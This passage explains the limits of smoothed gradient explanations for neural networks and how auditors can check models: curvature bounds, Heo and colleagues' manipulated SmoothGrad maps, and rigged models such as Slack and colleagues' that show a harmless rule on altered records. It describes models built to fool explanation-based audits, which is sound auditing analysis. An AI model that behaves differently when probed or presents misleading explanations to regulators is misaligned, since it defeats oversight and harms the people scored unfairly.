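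However, the smoothed explanation describes the rounded copy, not the network in use. At z = −0.1, the slope of ReLU is 0, but the slope of softplus with β = 1 is 0.475. As β approaches 0, the bound on instability approaches zero, but every unit's slope also approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the input. In that limit, every image gets the same gradient, so the explanation contains no information about the particular image. Smoothing makes the explanations of similar images agree again, but only moderate smoothing keeps them close to the original network's behaviour.

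Smoothing also makes it harder to manipulate the model. Heo and colleagues had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in VGG19's top-5 accuracy to get a convincing false map from SmoothGrad, compared with about 1 point for their other attacks. A regulator might notice such a drop, but only if they had a good idea of how accurate the model should be.

The curvature bound could become a stability certificate if someone computed its constant for a particular network and region. The certificate would rule out input attacks within that region, but it wouldn't detect a rigged model. The bank's rigged formula has the same gradient for every applicant, so its gradient explanation is perfectly stable and would qualify for any such certificate.

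Comparing real cases is a more direct check. A man and a woman with the same income and tax get scores 1.8 apart under both of the bank's formulas, whatever the attributions are. The comparison has to use real people, because if only the race in a defendant's file is switched, a model like Slack and colleagues' may apply its harmless rule to the altered record. Close matches become hard to find when there are many features.
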